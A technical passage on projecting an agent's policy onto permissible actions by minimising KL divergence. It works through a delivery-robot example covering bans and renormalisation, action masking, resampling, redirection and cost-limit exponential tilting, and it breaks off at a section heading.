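# Projecting a policy onto permissible actions by KL divergence

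## Policies, permissible actions and KL divergence

KL projection corrects a policy that breaks a rule. A policy assigns a probability to each action available to an agent in each situation. Even a policy that does its job well may sometimes lead to a forbidden action or exceed a limit on average cost. There are usually infinitely many policies that comply with the rule, and KL projection replaces the original with the closest one, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The original is called the base policy, π, and the replacement is called the projected policy, p*.

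We keep the new policy close to the base policy to preserve what was good about it. The base policy's probabilities usually reflect design or training for some task, and most of that is unrelated to a rule about, for example, pedestrians. A delivery robot could comply with such a rule perfectly by never leaving its depot, but it would then make no deliveries.

This report uses such a robot as its example throughout. The robot has four routes to its customers, and each route has a score, in arbitrary units, for the danger and nuisance it causes pedestrians.

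| Route | Probability under π | Cost to pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 0.5 | 4 |
| Cycle path | 0.3 | 2 |
| Pavement | 0.15 | 1 |
| Road | 0.05 | 0 |

Its average cost is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.75. We can read the probabilities as long-run shares of the robot's deliveries. When the situation is fixed like this, a policy is a list of probabilities that add up to one, so general results about probability distributions apply to it.

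### Permissible actions and compliant policies

A norm is a rule of conduct that prohibits, obliges or permits an action. "No robots in the park" is a prohibition. An obligation to use the road amounts to a prohibition on the park, the cycle path and the pavement, and a permission can exempt an action from a prohibition. The norms in force determine the set S of permissible actions. If the only norm is "No robots in the park", S consists of the cycle path, the pavement and the road.

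Projection needs a set of policies, the compliant set C, but S is a set of actions. The support of a policy is the set of actions to which it gives positive probability. A ban requires certain actions to have probability zero, so under a ban C contains every policy whose support lies inside S. With the park closed, S contains the three open routes, and C contains infinitely many policies, including "always take the road" and any split of the deliveries among those routes.

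A cost limit, by contrast, requires the policy's average cost to be at most some number τ, without banning any single action. If τ = 2, a robot that takes the park half the time and the road half the time has an average cost of 2 and complies, even though the park is the worst of the four routes. No list of permissible actions could express this constraint, because compliance depends on how often the robot takes each route. A ban, however, can be written as a cost limit by giving each banned action a cost of 1 and every other action a cost of 0, and setting τ = 0.

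Both kinds of constraint produce a convex set of policies, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set. To mix policies p and r, the agent tosses a biased coin and follows p with probability t and r with probability 1 − t. If p and r both give the park probability zero, so does the mixture. For a cost limit, the mixture's average cost is t times that of p plus 1 − t times that of r, which is at most τ if both policies meet the limit. Any combination of bans and cost limits also gives a convex set, because the mixture satisfies each constraint separately. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (Yu, 2022) lists sets defined by a bound on an average as examples of a slightly stronger property, in which the set also contains mixtures of infinitely many of its members.

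Some rules that seem sensible do not give a convex set of policies. If the robot must choose one route and always use it, "always pavement" and "always road" both comply, but an even mixture of them does not. Convexity matters because a convex set cannot have two different closest points to π. A later section discusses this result and when a closest point exists.

### The divergence and its conventions

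The KL divergence of a policy p from the base policy π is

D(p‖π) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / π(a) ),

with the sum running over all actions a. It is the average, under p, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose the park closes and all of its traffic is sent down the cycle path, which gives the probabilities 0, 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Only the cycle path contributes to the sum, so the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.78 nats. Sending the park's traffic to the pavement instead gives 0.65 × log(0.65/0.15), or about 0.95 nats. The first option has a smaller divergence because the cycle path had twice the pavement's probability under the base policy. Removing the park and rescaling the other three probabilities to sum to 1 gives the smallest possible divergence.

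The term for the park is 0 × log(0/0.5), which needs a convention because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It counts as zero, because x log x shrinks to zero as x does. An action that neither policy takes also contributes zero. But if p takes an action that π never takes, the term counts as plus infinity, because p(a) log(p(a)/π(a)) grows without bound as π(a) approaches zero. The divergence is therefore finite exactly when the support of p lies inside the support of π, as Csiszár notes in *Iterative Algorithms with an Information Geometry Background*.

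Suppose there is also a ferry, which the base policy π never uses. Any policy that puts even one delivery in a thousand on the ferry has infinite divergence from π, even if the ferry is harmless. Projection can remove actions and reweight the rest, but it cannot add an action that the base policy never takes, even a good one. If π instead put one delivery in a million on the ferry, a policy that raised this share to a tenth and cut the other routes in proportion would have a divergence of only about 1.06 nats.

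Single terms of the sum can be negative, wherever p takes an action less often than π does, but the total never is. The proof needs only the fact that log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Restricted to the actions in the support of p,

−D(p‖π) = Σ p(a) log( π(a) / p(a) ) ≤ Σ p(a) ( π(a) / p(a) − 1 ) = Σ π(a) − 1 ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the π(a) in the sum are some or all of the probabilities of a single policy, so they sum to at most one. Equality throughout requires p = π, so a policy has zero divergence only from itself. *Information Theory and Statistics*, a tutorial by Csiszár and Shields (2004), derives the same fact from the log-sum inequality, which also covers lists of numbers that do not sum to one.

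### Why the order of the arguments matters

The KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it is not symmetric and can violate the triangle inequality. If u is the policy that gives each of the four routes probability 0.25, then D(u‖π) is about 0.31 and D(π‖u) is about 0.24. To see how the triangle inequality can fail, consider three policies for an agent with two actions, which take the first action with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05. The divergence of the first policy from the third is about 0.83, but the divergences of the first from the second and the second from the third add up to only 0.37. The sum D(p‖π) + D(π‖p) is symmetric, but Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, points out that it is still not well behaved enough to serve as a general notion of nearness.

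A small divergence does guarantee a small change, though. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the probabilities under p and under π add up to at most the square root of 2D(p‖π). For the even-handed policy u, their sum is 0.6 and the bound is about 0.79.

Under a ban, only D(p‖π) can rank the compliant policies. Every compliant policy p gives the park probability zero, while π gives it 0.5, so D(π‖p) is infinite for all of them, whereas D(p‖π) is finite. The policy that minimises D(π‖p) over a set is called the reverse projection. Reverse projections are used in statistics, where, as Csiszár explains in the tutorial, fitting a model by maximum likelihood means finding the reverse projection of the observed frequencies onto the model. Under a cost limit, both orders can give finite values, and in general they select different policies.

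### The I-projection and its origins

The I-projection of π onto C, short for information projection, is the member of C that minimises D(p‖π):

p* = the p in C with the smallest D(p‖π).

For a ban, the projected policy is the base policy with the forbidden actions removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. For a cost limit, it is the base policy reweighted exponentially by cost.

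The idea comes from statistics. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the divergence explicitly in 1951, and Kullback later built a general approach to hypothesis testing around it, set out in a 1959 book. He called the quantity information for discrimination. His principle of minimum discrimination information was to choose, among the distributions that satisfy given constraints, the one with the least divergence from a reference distribution. Stein's lemma, which Csiszár reviews in *Information Theoretic Methods in Probability and Statistics*, explains the name. Suppose an observer watches n deliveries and must decide whether the robot is running p or π. Among tests with a fixed small chance of wrongly rejecting p, the best one mistakes π for p with a probability that falls roughly as e^(−nD(p‖π)). In this sense, the I-projection is the compliant policy that is hardest to tell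 apart from the base policy.

People computed such projections before they had a name. In 1937 Kruithof estimated the traffic between telephone exchanges by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of an earlier day's call table until their sums matched the new totals. Ireland and Kullback pointed out in 1968 that each rescaling is an I-projection.

In a 1975 paper, Csiszár treated Kullback's minimisation problem geometrically, with the constraints as a convex set and the solution as a projection onto that set, using KL divergence in the role of squared Euclidean distance. This approach led to general theorems on when the minimiser exists and what form it takes, which Csiszár proved without the usual Lagrange multipliers. It also covers some older methods. For instance, when π gives every action the same probability, the I-projection is the compliant policy with the greatest entropy, which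 connects it to the maximum-entropy method that Jaynes used in statistical physics.

### Sanov's theorem

There are many ways to measure how far apart two policies are, so the choice of KL divergence needs a reason. One reason comes from considering how the base policy's actions would be distributed if they were permissible by chance.

Suppose the robot makes n deliveries and draws each route independently from π. The observed route frequencies will usually be near π, but occasionally they will satisfy the constraint by chance. Any one sequence of deliveries with frequencies p has probability e^(−n(H(p) + D(p‖π))), where H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a) is the entropy of p. There are roughly e^(nH(p)) such sequences. The entropy cancels when these two quantities are multiplied, so the probability of seeing the frequencies p is roughly e^(−nD(p‖π)).

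The word "roughly" covers a factor no larger than the number of frequency lists that n deliveries can produce. With four routes, there are 176,851 such lists for 100 deliveries, and the number grows only about as fast as n³, so the exponential dominates for large n. The total probability of compliant frequencies then depends almost entirely on the compliant list with the smallest divergence. This is Sanov's theorem (1957): as n grows, −(1/n) times the logarithm of the probability of landing in C approaches the smallest value of D(p‖π) over C. Among compliant frequencies, those near the I-projection are by far the most likely to arise by chance from π.

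Over 100 deliveries, the two proposals for the closed park correspond to a record of 80 by cycle path, 15 by pavement and 5 by road, and a record of 30, 65 and 5. Under π, the first record is about 26 million times as likely as the second. Multiplying the difference between the proposals' divergences by 100 and exponentiating gives 21 million, so the approximation is already fairly good at 100 deliveries.

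The version of the theorem that Csiszár proves in the tutorial does not cover bans. It requires, in effect, that C be a solid region with no thin parts. A cost limit meets this condition as long as τ is above the lowest cost of any action, but a ban never does, because the policies that give the park zero probability form a flat face at the edge of the space of policies. The conclusion still holds for bans, and Csiszár states it in his survey under a weaker condition that they satisfy. For the robot, one can also check it by hand. The chance that none of n deliveries goes through the park is 0.5 to the power n, or about one in a million for 20 deliveries.

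A companion result, the Gibbs conditioning principle, describes the long runs whose frequencies happen to comply. In such a run, any small, fixed number of the deliveries behave almost like independent draws from p*. Csiszár proves this for convex sets under mild further conditions. An observer who kept only the records of the compliant runs would see a robot that appeared to be following the projected policy all along.

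How much this argument matters depends on whether the base probabilities reflect real knowledge about which routes work. If they do, the likeliest compliant behaviour is a reasonable thing to want, and KL divergence is the measure that identifies it. The projection also preserves any probabilities that are accidents of training. The theorem assumes that the draws are independent and come from one fixed situation, and it concerns only likelihood. Two compliant policies could have the same divergence from π while one delivers far more parcels on time.

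## Removing forbidden actions and renormalising

When the city closes the park to robots, half of the robot's deliveries need another route. The base policy gives the cycle path, the pavement and the road a total probability π(S) of 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.5. Dividing each of these three probabilities by the total gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to one again. This operation is renormalisation, and its result, π_S, has the formula

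π_S(a) = π(a) / π(S) for a in S, and π_S(a) = 0 for every other action.

The proof that π_S is the compliant policy closest to π uses only the fact that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical.

### Why the renormalised policy is the closest

Take any policy p whose support lies inside S. Only permissible actions contribute to D(p‖π), and for each of them π(a) equals π(S) × π_S(a). Substituting this into the definition gives

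D(p‖π) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / (π(S) π_S(a)) )

= Σ p(a) log( p(a) / π_S(a) ) − log π(S) × Σ p(a)

= D(p‖π_S) − log π(S).

The last line holds because p puts all its probability on S, so Σ p(a) = 1. The term −log π(S) is the same for every compliant policy, so the choice of p affects only D(p‖π_S), which is zero if p = π_S and positive otherwise. Therefore π_S is the unique projected policy p*, and its divergence from π is −log π(S). This assumes that π(S) > 0; a later section covers the case where the base policy never takes a permissible action.

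For the robot, the smallest divergence a compliant policy can have is −log 0.5 = log 2, or 0.693 nats. Sending all the park's traffic down the cycle path had a divergence of 0.785. By the identity, this is the minimum of 0.693 plus 0.092 for departing from the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Sending the traffic to the pavement instead adds 0.260 to the minimum.

Researchers in several fields have proved this standard result. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NaviAgent*, give the proof above for an agent that chooses among software tools. They also cover policies that act in many situations, each with its own permissible actions. If closeness means the average divergence over situations, with fixed weights, each situation can be solved separately by renormalising. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), which concerns databases of machine-read text, derives the same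 minimum in one line from the log-sum inequality.

*Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) extends the result to continuous distributions, but it incorrectly gives the smallest divergence as the probability of the permitted set. The correct value is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the permitted set already has a probability close to one, the projection changes almost nothing, so the divergence must be close to zero rather than one.

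### The cost of a ban

The divergence −log π(S) depends only on π(S), the probability that the base policy takes a permissible action. Renormalisation multiplies the probability of every permissible action by 1/π(S), and the divergence is the logarithm of that factor. Suppose the robot's base policy takes the road with probability 0.05. Banning the road gives a divergence of −log 0.95, or 0.05 nats. Requiring the robot to use the road makes the projected policy take it every time, and the divergence is log 20, or 3.0 nats.

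The KL divergence depends only on the total probability of the banned actions, so banning one common action gives the same divergence as banning many rare ones with the same total probability. It doesn't measure how much the ban hurts. If the road were the only way to reach some customers, banning it would do more damage to the delivery service than closing the park, even though the divergence is only 0.05 nats.

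### Odds, repeated bans and conditioning

Every permissible action's probability grows by the same factor, so the ratio between any two of them doesn't change. The robot took the cycle path twice as often as the pavement before the ban, and it still does afterwards. No other compliant policy preserves all these ratios, because the probabilities must sum to one and only one set of probabilities with these ratios does.

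A second projection onto the same set changes nothing, because a policy that already complies has π(S) = 1. The order of successive bans does not affect the final policy. Suppose the city closes the park and then the road. The first ban leaves 0.6 of the deliveries on the cycle path, 0.3 on the pavement and 0.1 on the road, and the second leaves two thirds on the cycle path and one third on the pavement. Closing the road first, or both at once, gives the same policy. The KL divergences of the successive projections also add up to the divergence of the combined one. Closing the park adds 0.693 nats and then closing the road adds 0.105. In the opposite order, the road adds 0.051 and the park 0.747. Both pairs sum to −log 0.45, or about 0.80.

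This holds for adding bans but not for lifting them, because the projected policy contains no record of how often the robot went through the park before the ban. A designer who expects the rules to change should therefore keep the base policy and project it again each time they do.

Renormalisation is the same calculation as conditioning in probability theory. π_S(a) is the probability that the robot took route a, given that it took a permissible route. *The Probability of a Possibility* (2013) describes conditioning as redistributing the weight of the excluded possibilities among the remaining ones, in proportion to the weight each already has. Excluding the park frees a weight of 0.5, of which the cycle path receives 0.3, the pavement 0.15 and the road 0.05.

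### Masking

Most learned policies do not store probabilities directly. A neural network produces a score z(a) for each action, often called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), with the sum running over all actions b.

Masking sets the score of every forbidden action to minus infinity before this step. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the forbidden actions add nothing to the sum. The permissible actions keep their numerators but share a smaller denominator, which renormalises their probabilities. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) gives an example in which three actions have a probability of one third each, and masking one leaves the others with one half each.

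Programs often use a large negative number in place of minus infinity. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, suggest −100,000,000. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the forbidden action's probability is then only virtually zero. With −100,000,000, however, the probability has over 43 million zeros after the decimal point, so a computer rounds it to zero.

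A more serious problem occurs when a situation has no permissible action. If masking sets every score to minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero and the program fails visibly. If it uses a large negative number instead, all the scores are equal, so the agent picks a forbidden action uniformly at random without an error message.

Engineers also use masks during training, mainly because some action sets are huge. Huang and Ontañón cite the video game Dota 2, in which agents choose from 1,837,080 actions, most of them invalid at any moment. They proved that when training uses a mask, the usual learning rule improves the masked policy itself. They also trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game, on four maps from 4 × 4 to 24 × 24 squares. The mask limited which unit the agent could command and which it could attack. The masked agents reached an average score of 40 on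 every map. Agents trained without a mask received a penalty for each invalid action. With the best of four penalty sizes, they matched that score on the smallest map, but on the three larger maps no penalty size produced an average above 1. Each average covers only four training runs, though the gap is very wide.

When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average score fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. On the largest map, the agents tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. This happened because training never adjusts the score the network gives a masked action. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) notes that training therefore lowers the score of a permissible action that turns out badly but leaves the scores of forbidden actions unchanged.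 A network trained with a mask has not learned to avoid forbidden actions, so the mask has to stay in place when the agent is in use.

### Resampling

The other implementation leaves the scores alone. The agent draws an action from π, checks it before acting, and draws again if it is forbidden. The first permissible action to come up is the one the agent takes. For this to be action a on the kth draw, the first k − 1 draws must all be forbidden, which has probability (1 − π(S))^(k−1), and the next must be a. Summing over k gives

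π(a) × ( 1 + (1 − π(S)) + (1 − π(S))² + … ) = π(a) / π(S),

so resampling produces the renormalised policy exactly.

Let N be the average number of draws that resampling takes. The agent always makes one draw. With probability 1 − π(S) that draw is forbidden, and the agent then needs N more draws on average. So N = 1 + (1 − π(S))N, which gives N = 1/π(S). The robot needs two draws on average with the park closed, and twenty if only the road is open. The KL divergence of the renormalised policy from the original, in nats, is therefore the natural logarithm of N.

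Resampling requires checking only the actions drawn, whereas masking requires checking every action in advance. This is an advantage when there are too many actions to go through, or when the only available test is a slow simulation of one action at a time. But the number of draws can grow quickly. In Huang and Ontañón's game, usually only two units could take orders. An agent that picked squares uniformly at random would need an average of 8 draws to find one of them on the smallest map and 288 on the largest.

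Practical systems limit the number of attempts. *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions* (Theile, Bernardini and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agent usually resamples until a timeout and then takes a fixed safe action. The resulting policy is no longer a KL projection. If the robot takes the road after three rejected draws, it times out on one delivery in eight, and the road's share rises from 0.1 to about 0.21. If it times out after one rejected draw, the road receives all of the park's probability, and its share becomes 0.55.

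### Redirecting to the nearest permitted action

Renormalisation moves a tenth of the park's deliveries to the road, even if the road has nothing in common with the park. An alternative is to move each forbidden action's probability to the most similar permissible action. If the cycle path is most similar to the park, the robot's new policy is 0, 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

The philosopher David Lewis introduced this rule in 1976, under the name imaging, to revise beliefs about which possible world is the actual one. *Imaging Uncertainty* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) recounts his example. Three worlds have a probability of one third each, and the third is ruled out. Conditioning gives the other two one half each. If the second world is the closest to the third, imaging moves the third world's probability to the second, which then has two thirds, while the first stays at one third. Lewis held that each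 rule makes a minimal change, in its own sense. Conditioning preserves the ratios between the remaining probabilities, while imaging involves "no gratuitous movement of probability from worlds to dissimilar worlds".

Lewis assumed that every world has exactly one closest alternative. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) calls this assumption crucial to his procedure. Peter Gärdenfors later relaxed it, so that a world's probability can spread over several others. *Revising Incompletely Specified Convex Probabilistic Belief Bases* (2016) gives a version in which equally close worlds receive equal shares. If the cycle path and the pavement were equally close to the park, each would gain 0.25.

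Redirection is also a projection, but under Wasserstein distance rather than KL divergence. The Wasserstein distance between two policies is the least total effort needed to turn one into the other, where the effort of moving probability between two actions is proportional to the amount moved and the distance between them. (A common variant squares the distances.) Probability on a forbidden action has to move at least as far as the nearest permissible one, and redirection moves it exactly that far. *Stochastic Wasserstein Gradient Flows using Streaming Data* (2023) proves that redirection is the projection for continuous distributions, provided every point has a single nearest permitted point.

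Redirection lacks some of renormalisation's convenient properties, such as giving the same result regardless of the order in which actions are forbidden. Suppose that the park is most like the cycle path and next most like the road, while the cycle path is most like the pavement. If the city closes the park and then the cycle path, the traffic from both moves to the pavement, which ends up with 0.95 of the deliveries. If it closes the cycle path first, the cycle path's traffic moves to the pavement and the park's traffic later moves to the road, so the pavement ends up with only 0.45. Renormalisation gives the pavement 0.75 in either order. An engineer who uses redirection can avoid the problem by starting again from the base policy whenever the rules change.

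Unlike renormalisation, redirection works when the base policy never takes a permissible action. A robot that always used the park would move to the cycle path, whereas renormalisation would require dividing by zero. Redirection can also introduce actions that the base policy never took. If the unused ferry were the route most similar to the park, half the deliveries would go by ferry.

### What total variation leaves open

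Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities under two policies. It is also the share of decisions on which the two policies differ when their choices are matched as closely as possible. Any compliant policy must remove all probability from the forbidden actions, so its total variation distance from π is at least 1 − π(S). The distance equals this minimum exactly when no permissible action loses probability.

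Renormalisation and redirection both meet this condition, as do many other rules. With the park closed, every policy in the table below is at a total variation distance of 0.5 from π. The figures are rounded to two decimal places.

| What happens to the park's deliveries | Cycle path | Pavement | Road | KL divergence from π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared in proportion (renormalisation) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
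| Shared equally | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| All to the cycle path (redirection) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| All to the road (fixed fallback) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 1.32 |

All four rules can keep the robot's permissible choices unchanged and replace only its trips through the park. They differ in what they replace those trips with, and total variation does not determine which replacement to use.

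Minimising the sum of squared differences gives equal sharing, which philosophers have also defended. Eva and Hartmann describe it as a case of an updating rule by Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew, who argued for the rule on grounds of accuracy. Critics object that it distorts the ratios between probabilities. Equal sharing has a further drawback for policies, because the result depends on how finely one lists the actions. If the list had separate entries for the left and right pavements, each with a base probability of 0.075, equal sharing would give the pavements 0.40 between them instead of 0.32. Renormalisation gives them 0.3 with either list.

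KL divergence selects one policy from all those that tie on total variation, and many other measures select the same one. These measures have the form Σ π(a) f( p(a)/π(a) ), where f is a convex function. KL divergence uses f(t) = t log t, total variation uses f(t) = |t − 1|/2, and the chi-squared divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)². Under a ban, the forbidden actions contribute the same amount whatever p is. By Jensen's inequality, the rest of the sum is smallest when the ratio p(a)/π(a) is the same for every permissible action, as it is after renormalisation. If the graph of f has no straight stretches, the renormalised policy is the only one that minimises the sum. The graph for total variation consists of two straight lines that meet at t = 1, so every policy whose ratio is at least one for each permissible action minimises the sum. A designer imposing only bans could therefore use the chi-squared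 divergence instead of KL divergence and get the same policy. The choice between the two matters only for other constraints, such as cost limits.

### When to redirect and when to renormalise

Redirection depends entirely on the measure of similarity. According to *About Updating* (2013), most criticism of imaging targets the idea of closeness between worlds, and the same difficulty affects actions. The cycle path may be nearest to the park on the map but the pavement nearest in journey time. Theile and colleagues warn that an action close to the original may perform much worse. Similarity can also work against the purpose of a norm. If the city closed the park to protect pedestrians, the permissible route most like the park may well be the one with the most pedestrians.

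Redirection makes sense where actions have a natural order and the forbidden choice indicates what the agent was trying to do. Suppose the robot chooses among speeds of 4, 6, 8 and 10 km/h, and a new rule forbids anything above 8. A robot that would have chosen 10 presumably needed to move fast, so 8 is the best permitted choice. Renormalisation would sometimes have it move at 4 km/h instead. Cutting a value back to the nearest limit is called clipping, which a later section discusses for continuous actions.

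Renormalisation suits actions with no trustworthy measure of similarity between them, and cases where the base probabilities are a good guide to which alternatives work. It goes wrong when the forbidden choice depended on circumstances that the policy's description leaves out. Suppose half the robot's customers live in the north of the city and half in the south. For northern customers, it takes the park with probability 0.8 and the cycle path with probability 0.2. For southern customers, the probabilities are 0.2 for the park, 0.4 for the cycle path, 0.3 for the pavement and 0.1 for the road. Averaging over all customers gives the base probabilities used so far. Renormalising this average sends some northern deliveries along the pavement and the road, which the robot never used for northern customers and which may not go there.

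The designer can also fix this without a similarity measure, by treating north and south as separate situations and renormalising in each. Every northern delivery then takes the cycle path, and the southern ones split 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The cycle path carries 0.75 of all deliveries, much closer to the 0.8 under redirection than to the 0.6 from the pooled policy. The average divergence rises from 0.69 to 0.92 nats because it now includes changes that pooling hides.

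## Keeping average cost within a limit

Instead of closing the park, the city could require the robot's average cost to pedestrians to be at most 1.5. The base policy averages 2.75, but many other policies would comply. The one closest to the base policy multiplies each route's base probability by exp(−λc(a)), where c(a) is the route's cost, and then renormalises. This is called exponential tilting, and λ sets its strength. For this limit, λ is about 0.70, so each extra unit of cost roughly halves a route's probability relative to the others. The cycle path has a cost one unit higher than the pavement, so it goes from being twice as likely as the pavement to almost exactly as likely.

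### Deriving the exponential form

Suppose first that the average cost must equal τ. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a number to each constraint and adds the constraints to the quantity being minimised:

L = Σ p(a) log( p(a)/π(a) ) + λ( Σ p(a)c(a) − τ ) + ν( Σ p(a) − 1 ).

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each p(a) is zero:

log( p(a)/π(a) ) + 1 + λc(a) + ν = 0.

Solving for p(a) gives π(a) exp(−λc(a)) times exp(−1 − ν). The last factor is the same for every action, so it only makes the probabilities sum to one. The solution is therefore

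p_λ(a) = π(a) exp(−λc(a)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ π(b) exp(−λc(b)).

*Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) gives this derivation for a radio transmitter that has to avoid jamming.

A zero derivative only identifies a candidate, but a short identity proves that the candidate is the closest policy. Write m(p) for the average cost of a policy p. The logarithm of p_λ(a)/π(a) is −λc(a) − log Z(λ), so for any policy p,

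D(p‖π) = D(p‖p_λ) − λm(p) − log Z(λ).

Setting p = p_λ gives D(p_λ‖π) = −λm(p_λ) − log Z(λ), and subtracting this from the line above gives

D(p‖π) = D(p_λ‖π) + D(p‖p_λ) + λ( m(p_λ) − m(p) ).

Suppose λ ≥ 0 and p_λ has an average cost of exactly τ. Every policy that meets the limit has m(p) ≤ τ, so the last term is zero or positive. The middle term is positive unless p = p_λ. Every other compliant policy is therefore further from π than p_λ is. Yu uses the same identity and notes that when p and p_λ have equal average costs, it becomes an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem, with divergences in place of squared lengths.

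The exponential form is specific to KL divergence. *ReSPO* (2026), a paper on training a policy with data from a different one, explains that the condition for the minimum is a sum of logarithms, so the constraint becomes a separate factor that multiplies the base policy. The chi-squared divergence selects the same policy as KL divergence under a ban, but with a cost limit it makes p(a)/π(a) fall linearly with cost until it reaches zero. For the robot with τ = 1.5, it gives the park a probability of 0.06, compared with 0.13 under KL divergence. When the limit is below about 1.32, the chi-squared solution gives the park zero probability, which an exponential factor never does.

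### Finding λ

The formula for p_λ does not say which λ produces the required average, and there is usually no closed expression for it. But raising λ always lowers the average cost, which makes the right value easy to find. The derivative of log p_λ(a) with respect to λ is m(p_λ) − c(a). So as λ rises, a route gains probability while it costs less than the current average and loses probability once it costs more. Multiplying this derivative by p_λ(a)c(a) and summing over actions gives the slope of the average cost:

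dm(p_λ)/dλ = m(p_λ)² − Σ p_λ(a)c(a)² = −(variance of the cost under p_λ).

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all the actions π takes have the same cost. Otherwise the average cost strictly decreases as λ increases, so at most one λ gives an average of τ.

A program can find λ by bisection. At λ = 0 the robot's average is 2.75 and at λ = 1 it is 1.12, so the λ for τ = 1.5 lies between 0 and 1. The midpoint, 0.5, gives 1.83, which is too high. The next midpoint, 0.75, gives 1.43, which is low enough, so λ is between 0.5 and 0.75. Twenty halvings locate λ to within a millionth. If the starting interval is too short, the program can double its upper end until the average drops below τ. It should return the upper end of the final interval, because the average at the lower end is slightly above τ.

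The identity also gives a lower bound for checking the answer. For any λ ≥ 0, every compliant policy has a divergence from π of at least −λτ − log Z(λ). With λ = 1 and τ = 1.5, this bound is 0.365 nats. Yu proves that the largest such bound equals the smallest divergence of any compliant policy. An engineer who has a compliant policy and a value of λ can subtract the bound from the policy's divergence to find the most that further search could reduce it.

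### From a loose limit to an impossible one

The projected policy for several limits is as follows, with probabilities and divergences rounded to two decimal places.

| Limit τ | λ | Park | Cycle path | Pavement | Road | KL divergence from π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 or more | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
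| 1 | 1.11 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 1.58 |
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

If the base policy π already meets the limit, it is its own projection. Tilting it anyway would make it safer, but would also change it when the rule requires no change.

If the limit τ is below the base policy's average cost but above the lowest cost of any action, the projected policy's average cost is exactly τ. This is because mixing in a little of π would bring any policy with a lower average closer to π while keeping it within the limit. In the table, the cycle path's share rises and then falls, peaking at τ = 2, where the average cost equals the cycle path's own cost.

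If the limit equals the lowest cost, the policy must put all its probability on the lowest-cost actions. No finite λ achieves this, because the other actions always keep some probability. As λ grows, though, the tilted policy approaches the base policy renormalised over the lowest-cost actions, which is the projected policy for this limit. For the robot, this limit permits only the road, so the divergence is 3.0 nats, the same as for an obligation to use the road.

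If the limit is below the lowest action cost, no policy can comply. For example, if the city closed the road and set τ = 0.5, even a robot that always used the pavement would exceed the limit by 0.5. In this case, Chen and Zhou's program minimizes the violation by choosing among the least risky actions, and records it. These cases assume that the base policy sometimes takes the lowest-cost action; a later section covers base policies that never do.

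### What λ measures

As the city loosens the limit τ, the smallest possible divergence falls at rate λ. This divergence is V(τ) = −λτ − log Z(λ), where λ depends on τ. Changing τ changes V directly through the first term and indirectly through λ, which appears in both terms. The derivative of the first term with respect to λ is −τ, and the derivative of the second is m(p_λ), which equals τ. The two indirect effects therefore cancel, leaving dV/dτ = −λ.

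At τ = 1.5, λ is 0.70, so raising the limit to 1.6 should reduce the KL divergence by about 0.070 nats. The actual reduction is 0.067 nats because λ drops to 0.64 over that interval. At τ = 0.5, the same increase would reduce the divergence by more than twice as much. If the city is willing to negotiate, a small concession would preserve the most of the base policy where λ is largest. λ is measured in nats per unit of cost score, not in parcels or money, so doubling both the limit and every route's cost score halves λ.

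A designer can also fix λ and drop the limit. The tilted policy p_λ minimises D(p‖π) + λm(p), where the second term is a penalty of λ nats per unit of average cost. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this version with a learned prediction of each action's cost, and adjusts λ after each episode according to whether the agent went over its budget. The paper proves that a higher λ never raises the predicted cost of the next step, but notes that the total cost of an episode might still rise, since different actions lead to different later situations and the prediction covers only one step.

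When the agent faces several situations, λ varies between them if each has its own limit, but is the same in all of them if the limit applies to their overall average. In the delivery example, the base policies for customers in the north and south of the city have average costs of 3.6 and 1.9. If the city sets a single limit of 2 on the overall average, λ is 0.75 in both halves. The northern deliveries then average 2.94 and the southern ones 1.06, with an average divergence of 0.27 nats. A separate limit of 2 on each half would leave the south unchanged and force every northern delivery onto the cycle path, at a divergence of 0.80 nats. The single limit changes the base policy far less, but pedestrians in the north bear almost three times the cost of those in the south.

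### Why a cost limit cannot replace a ban

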